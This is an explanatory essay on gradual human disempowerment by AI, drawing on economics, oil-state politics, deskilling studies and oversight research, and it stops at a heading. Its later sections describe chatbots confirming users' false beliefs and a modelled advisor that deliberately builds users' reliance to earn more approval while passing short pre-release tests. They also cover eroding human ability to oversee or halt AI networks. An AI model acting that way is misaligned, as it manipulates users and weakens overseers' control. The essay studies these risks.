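Businesses' need for customers protects people's jobs less than it might seem to. A carmaker that replaces its staff with robots saves all of their wages and loses only the sales of the few cars those workers would have bought. Every other carmaker has the same incentive. Businesses could also sell more to one another and to the people who owned the machines.

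Votes could do much more. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people who lost their wages could vote for a share of what the machines produced, for example by taxing them. It is less certain that a state that no longer needed these people's taxes would still respond to their votes.

The horses did not die out, either. The American Horse Council estimated in 2023 that the United States had about 6.6 million of them, mostly kept for riding, racing and shows. That count is not strictly comparable with the older farm figures. It does suggest that people can support a fair number of animals because they like them, although the horses had no say in how they lived.

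### Would owning capital be enough?

If people owned the machines, they could live on the profits even if their own work was worth almost nothing. Similarly, owners of capital would have profited from the tractor whether or not they owned horses.

Many people own very little, though. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that about 42% had no shares in 2022. When poorer households do have wealth, it is often in a house, which doesn't help produce chips or robots. Much of the growth in AI is also in private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into.

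Trammell argues that wages used to keep this inequality in check. A worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra piece earned them less and workers became more valuable. That would stop once robots could use the tools instead. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. Its Gini coefficient would then be at least 0.75, higher than the record for any country's income, which is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

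Even people who start with plenty of capital might not keep their position. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed a great deal of investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats were minor players at best.

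Millidge thinks landowners lost out partly because growth came from new kinds of business that outsiders found hard to judge. A landowner knew how much a field could earn from wheat but not how much it could earn as the site of a cotton mill, so he tended to charge too little rent, and the mill owner kept the difference. Today's investors have a similar problem, since no index fund includes every promising start-up. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than anyone could follow.

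Small, repeated losses could greatly reduce people's share of capital even as they grew richer. Suppose that in each round of investment, 1% of people's share of all capital passes to AI systems. After 69 rounds, people own half of the total. But if the economy grows by 5% a round, it will be 29 times its original size by then, and people will own more than 14 times as much as they did at the start. Millidge accepts that almost everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share shrank towards zero, but his main concern is the loss of power.

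AI systems cannot legally own property today, so the leak he describes would require a change in the law or some way around it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Such a company could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate that lets it spend the company's money. Under this arrangement, humans would remain the legal owners and it would be easier to find somebody to sue. But an owner might not understand the business well, and would then have little control over it despite her formal authority.

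One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the copy of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and estates, not those that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. The history of the nobles seems to support both sides, since some families stayed comfortable for centuries but the class as a whole lost control of the economy.

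A more serious objection is that the aristocrats had to rely on people with interests of their own. If AI systems reliably served their owners, it would be as if a fixed share of the industrialists and workers had worked to make the aristocrats richer. The owners would have expert advice about new businesses and no reason to fear their managers. That would prevent most of the ways the aristocrats lost wealth, but only for people who started with capital, and only if loyal AI systems could compete with the rest. Another reader doubted that ownership would protect people from AI systems that were good at persuading them to accept bad deals.

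The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also warns that labour-replacing AI would give society less reason to care about people. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a hopeful version in which the world resembles a "much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives very well on the proceeds, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world, which would fall short of coexistence.

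### The price of land and electricity

A falling share of wealth can hurt people even while their wealth is growing. Machines can make bread and candles cheaper, but land goes to whoever bids the most. If people's incomes doubled while companies bidding for the same land became ten times richer, people could end up with less land.

Data centres still use only a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the total. These figures include ordinary computing, such as email and video, as well as AI.

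The burden is much heavier in some places. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban homes combined, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Single sites have also become very large. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At full power it would use as much electricity as roughly 750,000 average American homes.

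This can already affect what households pay. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that data centres, some of them only planned, had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. That comes to about $140 for each person served, though businesses pay part of it.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in American states where demand had grown faster. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so new customers can help to pay for it. But prices can rise when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines.

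Land is harder to add, but it is plentiful for now. Trammell notes that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but says land might become much more valuable if people started filling the world with solar panels and robot factories. Many people would then have the same trouble with their landlords as the candle maker. Tenants would suffer most, while a farmer with 400 acres could do very well.

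### What the labour market shows in 2026

So far, the clearest signs of harm are among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also reported no widespread displacement of workers, and Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates in 2026.

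These findings are compatible. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may take a job in a school office instead. That lowers employment in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment, and the unemployment rate does not measure how much less she earns. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and cutting back later.

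Most American firms do not yet report using AI. The share that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. Large companies are further ahead. The consultancy McKinsey found in the same month that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37%.

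We would expect steady employment in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, but seeing it doesn't rule out their worse ones. Wages also rise a little in their baseline AGI scenario before they collapse. An earlier warning might be that pay in jobs exposed to automation stops rising while their employers keep producing more.

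## Would institutions still serve people they no longer needed?

People who lost their wages could vote for a share of what the machines produced, but that would help them only if governments still had to listen. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed on people's side only because they could not run without people. The argument, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has four premises:

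1. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will fill these roles more cheaply or better, so institutions will need people less.
3. Competition punishes institutions that keep people in roles that machines could fill.
4. When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they become less able to defend their influence over the other two.

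If all four are true, people could lose influence step by step until they could no longer win it back.

The claim that need is part of why institutions have served people is easier to accept than the original claim that it is the only reason. Rich countries spend an average of roughly 8% of their output on public pensions, although most pensioners neither work nor fight. But pensioners vote, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Nobody knows how generous a state would be if it didn't need people of any age.

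Songs, religions and political ideas have always needed people to pass them on, which limits how much they can harm those people. A belief that made everyone who held it stop eating would die out with its believers. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what circulated, a belief could spread without benefiting the people who held it. For now, a song written by AI needs human listeners to make money, so people probably have more influence over culture than they would over automated freight.

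### From the tax office to the ballot box

Rulers have often listened to people to get money from them. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Governments today get most of their money from people's work. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate income tax supplies about a tenth.

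Suppose educating a girl costs the state $150,000 and she later pays $400,000 in tax on her wages. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would still pay for her schooling. If automation pushes wages down so far that she will pay only $20,000, educating her loses the state money, and a power line to a new data centre looks like a better investment.

The minister doesn't close the school that year, because parents vote. But ten AI companies now pay most of the country's taxes, and any of them could build its next data centre abroad, so she takes their calls first. A general strike would once have emptied the treasury within months, but now it costs the treasury very little. The tax office and the police have replaced most of their staff with AI systems, so fewer people are able to refuse an order. Both main parties rely on the companies for donations and for the software that runs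 their campaigns, and both promise to keep the companies' taxes low. Voters can still change the government, but doing so barely changes the budget.

A government might lose an election and refuse to leave. In the past it would have needed soldiers, clerks and power-station workers to go along. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. A government with an automated army and civil service would need far fewer people to cooperate.

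If wages collapsed, tax revenue would shift from workers to companies almost automatically, but voting power would not disappear in the same way, because a party that needs votes would still have a reason to offer voters a share of the companies' taxes. The argument therefore holds only if people also lose their influence as voters after losing the leverage that taxes and strikes gave them.

This could happen without the machines being hostile or having the tendency to spread that Hendrycks feared. The tax system collects the tax and the campaign software writes the leaflets, as their owners asked. Even the minister may mean well, since the companies' taxes pay for the hospitals.

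Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in another. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would bring them more profit and influence.

### Income from AI and income from oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil rather than from their citizens' work. These governments often neglect their people, since better schools do little to bring more oil out of the ground. Social scientists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the *resource curse*. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect a similar "intelligence curse" once governments and companies earn their money from AI.

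*The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaced workers would make people less profitable, while surveillance and armed drones would make revolts easier to put down. Drago and Laine think this could be worse than a state's dependence on oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff the ministries and the army.

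They also argue that although parents may well keep wanting human teachers, the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools, and parents without wages could not pay for them.

Oil states vary a great deal, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison is a little unfair, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea had little oil income until the 1990s, but most Equatorial Guineans stayed very poor even after the money arrived.

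Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers of oil states spend on welfare when subversive movements threaten them. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, then tested their explanation on other countries. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south, and clinics and schools were a way to win people over. If they are right, the state spent money on people because theyposed a threat, even though it didn't need their taxes.

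### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil income lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner call this a landmark study, with almost 4,000 citations.

Comparing countries can mislead us about whether oil harms democracy, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil, and many of their tests even suggested the opposite, a "resource blessing".

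*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democratisation depended on the period. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships had about a 1.7% chance of becoming democracies each year, with or without oil. From 1981 to 2002, the chance was 3.7% for those without much oil and 1.6% for oil producers. At those rates, the chance of becoming a democracy at some point in those 22 years would have been 56% without much oil and 29% with it.

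The difference seems to come from who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One study that Andersen and Ross cite found that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Most of Haber and Menaldo's two centuries of data predates this change, and no country produced much oil before 1918.

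Andersen and Ross also point out that judging oil's effect on democracy requires comparing oil states with other countries. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the others did so much faster.

This reply is convincing about the timing, but oil's effect on a country's overall level of democracy was modest. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, or by nearly five points if they dated the change to 1984 instead of 1980. They think these figures understate the effect on autocracies, because the model also includes democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect on average.

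Research on oil gives us reason to fear that AI income would help existing autocrats stay in power, but much less reason to expect it to turn democracies into autocracies. This research tests only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because oil can replace citizens as a source of revenue but not as tax officials or palace guards.

Private companies, not governments, receive most of the income from AI today. Much the same was true of oil before the 1970s, when oil had no clear effect on democracy. But those oil companies were mostly foreign and took their profits home. An AI company that earned most of a country's income and stayed there might have a much greater interest in that country's politics.

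### Norway and Alaska

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is one of the most democratic countries. It has saved much of the money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries could easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an attentive press.

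One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions explain Norway's success. That criticism is fair, and Norway is also an imperfect guide to an automated economy, because some 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas and its government has always needed its workers.

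In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help with a budget deficit. Voters who wanted a share of AI income to last would be wise to protect the payments as well as the fund.

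### Would loyal machines protect people?

If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, a nurse could ask her AI whether the new budget was bad for her, and it could explain the budget, find other nurses who objected and help them organise. One reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on LessWrong argued that gradual disempowerment is the sort of problem that *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that people can correct, would solve.

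But the hospital is a user too. Its system would act in the hospital's interest, and would help it replace the nurse if that saved money. People also can't always stop a problem they understand. Fishermen may all know that the cod are running out and still keep fishing, because anyone who stops leaves more for the rest.

Fishermen do sometimes agree on quotas, and loyal AI could make such agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. Loyal AI would probably do a lot to prevent people from losing influence without noticing, but it would help less where they saw the danger and stood to lose too much by acting alone.

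In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a reader asked for a plausible story in which power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. If AI systems obey, somebody must be giving them orders. Competition might push owners to hand over more and more decisions, but an owner who can still order the systems to stop has kept some power. So if AI systems were loyal, rule by a few people seems more likely than a world that nobody controls, although the nurse might not notice much difference between the two.

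### Could people act early enough?

The argument may also underestimate how strongly people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as the companies' growing influence, but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

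Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their jobs might strike, found new parties or demand bans long before it could do the work. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*, a sharp break in society caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI. He doesn't claim it would end well, since it might involve serious conflict.

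Another advantage of acting early is that people would still have something to bargain with. While a government gets most of its revenue from taxing wages, a strike hurts it, and a party that ignores workers loses support.

However, competition between countries would make early action costly. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. If two countries started with equal economies, and one grew at that rate while the other kept people in their jobs and grew by 2% a year, the first economy would be about 18 times larger after 20 years. A gap that wide would leave the slower country dependent on its rival's goodwill, although poor countries do survive beside rich ones and wars of outright conquest have been rare since 1945.

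Jedlička's objection weakens the claim that disempowerment would happen by default. It gives less reason to think that resistance would succeed permanently, because a company that loses a vote on automation can try again the next year with more money.

### Farm workers and soldiers

Governments' need for people has fallen before. About 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. The US armed forces had more than 12 million people in 1945 and have about 1.3 million today, and conscription ended in 1973. Neither change ended democracy. The right to vote hasn't always depended on governments needing people, either. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893, when it had no mass army to fill.

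These cases show that people can lose one role without losing their political influence. But the farm workers moved to factories and offices, where they paid more tax than before, and the men the army no longer needed took civilian jobs. If AI took over most paid work, policing and soldiering within a few decades, people would lose several roles at once, with no obvious new ones to move into. No past democracy has gone through that, so these cases offer only limited reassurance.

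### Floods and drains

Institutions might also lose the ability to function without AI. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that *policy myopia*, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers, could cause this.

Imagine that a flood stays in the news because AI systems select stories that attract attention. The government buys rescue boats and puts off repairing the drains. It sends the drainage engineers to fill sandbags, and some of them resign. An AI system can draw up a plan in minutes, much faster than a committee, so the ministry starts using it. After several floods, ministers still sign the system's plans, but nobody left in the ministry can tell whether the plans are any good. The system also keeps following the priorities someone gave it years earlier, even if the public has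 since changed its mind.

Sahoo built a mathematical model in which the loss of human ability leads to more delegation, which leads to further loss. In his simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it.

These figures follow from Sahoo's modeling assumptions and are not estimates from real institutions. Crises can also strengthen long-term planning. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch spent decades building dams and storm barriers. Sahoo's model would be more useful if it could explain why some disasters lead to temporary fixes and others to lasting protection.

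His remedies don't depend on the dates. He would give institutions that work on prevention a budget that only a supermajority could change, and require people to deliberate on some major decisions even where AI would be faster, so that they don't lose the ability to do it. He accepts that this would waste money.

### How would anyone know?

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Sahoo on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether civilisation is organised around human flourishing even now, and asks how anyone would measure that. If it isn't, the decline may have begun long before AI. That is a good reason to measure how much influence people have while they still have plenty, because later losses will be hard to recognise without a baseline.

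AI researchers have a measure called *empowerment*, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that someone's choices can carry into what happens afterwards. A town council that can reliably bring about any one of eight budgets has three bits of empowerment. If AI agents draft only two budgets for the council to choose between, it has one bit. If the agents then carry out the chosen budget only half the time, and the other one the rest of the time, the council has zero bits, although its formal authority hasn't changed.

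The measure doesn't account for how much a decision matters. A council that can choose among eight colours for litter bins also has three bits. Any useful index would have to give more weight to important decisions, and people would disagree about which those are.

Simpler signs might be enough to start with. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. If taxes on AI companies and their customers rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments' incentives would have changed, even if ministers said otherwise. Researchers could also count how often elected bodies reject an AI system's recommendation, and how many of those rejections still stand five years later.

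### Losing influence and losing a living

As Millidge accepted, people could live in abundance while their share of capital shrank towards zero. That would be a relative loss of influence, whereas an absolute loss would leave them unable to get food, housing or care.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects those who hand over more control to AI to outcompete those who don't, until people have lost control of events, then of real resources, "and then soon there are no longer any humans around."

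The premises about cheaper machines and competition support the conclusion that people would lose relative influence. If AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, people's share of both falls, even if every institution still treats them well. The loss would be harder to reverse if changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforced one another.

Competition alone is a weaker reason to expect absolute loss, because supporting people could become quite cheap. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy produces today. Suppose a country gave its people that tenth and therefore grew by 16.2% a year, while a rival invested everything and grew by 18%. After 20 years, the country's economy would be about 27% smaller than its rival's. That might matter in a war, but the country could reduce the share as its economy grew without making anyone poorer,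 and the gap in growth rates would narrow.

For people to lose their living as well, those in control would have to be unwilling to pay even this much, or machines would have to outbid people for the land and energy they need. So absolute loss depends on the strongest version of the premise about need, that institutions look after people only because they need them. The oil states suggest that this is sometimes true and sometimes not. In Oman, for example, people had little political influence under the sultan, but child mortality fell sharply.

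That was still not coexistence, and the clinics were less secure than they looked. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that rulers who buy off their people when threatened can return to repression once the threat passes, and a ruler with an automated army would have much less to fear from a rebellion.

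## Could people still correct or stop a network they depended on?

A council can keep its legal authority over the agents that run its power grid but lose effective control of them without voting to give it up. The authority lasts until somebody repeals it, but the council can use it only if it maintains the necessary staff and equipment. It may save money by not replacing an experienced engineer who retires, and repairing the old control panel when it breaks can look like a waste.

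Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who hand over decisions to an AI system may still keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They use the term *capability–control gap* for the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, limit and interrupt them. Nobody can calculate this gap because its two sides have no common unit, and a widening gap may be harmless if the safeguards were more than sufficient to begin with. It is easier to estimate what people would lose by doing without the system for a while.

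### When is it worth stopping?

A simple rule is to stop a system when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a harm that stopping would prevent, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Dependence raises *C*.

Suppose engineers find a fault that gives the grid's agents a 2% chance of causing a blackout, which would cost the region $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million. To fix the fault, the engineers would have to run the grid by hand for a month.

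In the agents' second year, a month without them would cost $3 million, because the control room still works and most of the engineers remember how to use it. The region should stop the agents. By the tenth year, the engineers have retired, the control room has closed, and factories plan their shifts around prices that the agents set every few minutes. A month without the agents would now cost $80 million. The fault is as dangerous as before, but the region would do better to leave the agents running and accept the risk. A halt is now justified only if the chance of a blackout is above 16%, up from 0.6% in the second year.

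In this invented example, the old control room lets the region deal with the fault for $3 million instead of facing an expected loss of $10 million. Keeping the room and its staff ready is therefore worth up to $7 million for each such fault. In a year without faults, the spending on them looks wasted, which makes it easy to cut.

Dependence can raise the harm a network might cause as well as the cost of stopping it. If hospitals and water pumps came to rely on the same agents, a blackout might cost $5 billion. A 2% chance of that is an expected loss of $100 million, which would justify even an $80 million halt. So dependence makes a halt harder to justify only when the cost of stopping grows faster than the expected harm. If the harm were the end of civilisation, even a small chance of it would outweigh almost any cost, and people would argue mainly about how small the chance was.

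The rule is easy to misuse when losses build up slowly. If a council loses a little influence each year, the harm in any single year may never exceed the cost of stopping, even though the total over thirty years would. The council should count the harm from all future years, but annual budgets rarely include it.

### Reliance in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far people already defer to AI. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations where deference was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level of each other.

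They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs ("reality distortion"), with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They also rated signs of dependence, such as a user who wrote that they couldn't get through the day without Claude. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
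|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

In a severe case of reality distortion, Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues and intelligence agencies were stalking them. In many of the conversations about actions, users asked Claude for complete messages to send to a partner or relative, and seem to have sent them as written. Some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

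Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up than average, among the conversations they chose to rate. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them stayed satisfied. That is a problem for anyone who relies on users to notice when something has gone wrong. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, though different people may have started leaving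 ratings.

The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, and little can be learned about the rest of someone's life from a single conversation. Anthropic also makes both the chatbot and the model that rated it, although it had no obvious incentive to publish an unflattering result.

The study leaves out much of the dependence that would make stopping AI disruptive. A programmer who can no longer write code without Claude would probably not appear in it, because its first step removed purely technical conversations. Sharma and colleagues also don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. That is reasonable while the satellites work, but the forgotten skill matters to the stopping rule because it makes switching the satellites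 off more disruptive.

### Doctors who got used to AI

Medicine offers more direct evidence on lost skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

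In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to the AI performed without it. They looked at 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. Switching the AI off therefore meant losing its help and also finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before it arrived.

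The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in unassisted colonoscopies, according to HMP Global Learning Network. They didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unmeasured ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

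A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients found to have at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was not clearly different from the starting rate. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, differences small enough to be chance.

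The Norwegian result is consistent with a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors, but probably not one as large as the Polish figures suggest. However, the AI hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The two studies suggest that using AI can weaken a skill within months but doesn't always. Neither tested how quickly doctors regain a lost skill.

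People can also fail to correct AI while it is switched on. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Long experience gave only partial protection, as the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the experimenters had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than one would expect from a system in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake.

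The people who use a system can't always see its faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent check of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors saw the alarms one patient at a time, so none of them could work out how often the program was wrong overall.

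### Watching agents all day

Many rules for AI depend on a person who watches the system and can step in. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the abilities a person needs to do it.

A person using an agent to write software might have to approve 200 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. If one action a month is dangerous, or about one in 4,000, she may start clicking "approve" without reading after a few weeks, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Because the agent writes the code, she also gets less practice at writing it and understands less of what she approves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its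 tests.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The better an automatic system works, the less often its operator has to step in, and the less prepared the operator is to do so when needed. AI agents make this worse because they produce plans, messages and tool calls faster than anyone can read them.

Companies often train models on people's reactions, so if tired overseers approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

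This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from chatbots or older kinds of automation. The worry is widely shared, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate overseers and give them work that maintains their skills.

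Those measures take time, and people use agents mainly to save time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that real oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. If a firm's staff read every step properly, they might find that they could have done the work themselves.

### Advice that builds reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the protection people get from letting an AI system advise but not act can weaken over a long relationship. This restriction may seem safer because people can always ignore advice.

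In each round of the model, a person either follows the adviser's suggestion or does what she would have done anyway. The share of decisions in which she follows the advice can grow, because some messages encourage her to rely on the adviser, and it fades when those messages stop. Suppose, for illustration, that she receives one such message each round, that each leads her to follow the advice in a tenth of the decisions she still makes for herself, and that this effect never fades. If she starts out fully independent, she will follow the advice about half the time after seven rounds and 88% of the time after twenty.

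Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she could guarantee through her own choices, however bad the advice she gets. Suppose a driver can be sure of reaching a clinic by nine if she picks every turn herself. If she instead follows an app without thinking at half the junctions, a bad enough app could make her late. Even if the app never misleads her and she wants exactly what she always wanted, arriving on time now depends on the app as well as on her.

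This can happen even if the adviser doesn't want power. In the model, the adviser is rewarded for the person's approval in each round, and it can give up some reward early to build up her reliance and earn more later. In a worked example, doing so is never worthwhile in sessions of fifteen rounds, but it is in sessions of sixteen. A company could therefore test an adviser in short sessions, find nothing wrong, and release it into relationships that last for years.

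In the model, a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits the loss, but checking that influence once, before release, does not. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make people rely on it. Neither the cap nor the wiping reverses the effects of past advice.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out the possibility that a driver sees the suggested turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route, so it probably makes people look more passive than they are. It also leaves out the possibility that her driving gets worse or that what she wants changes, either of which could make the loss worse. The model also doesn't show that today's chatbots behave this way.

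### Leaving a personal agent

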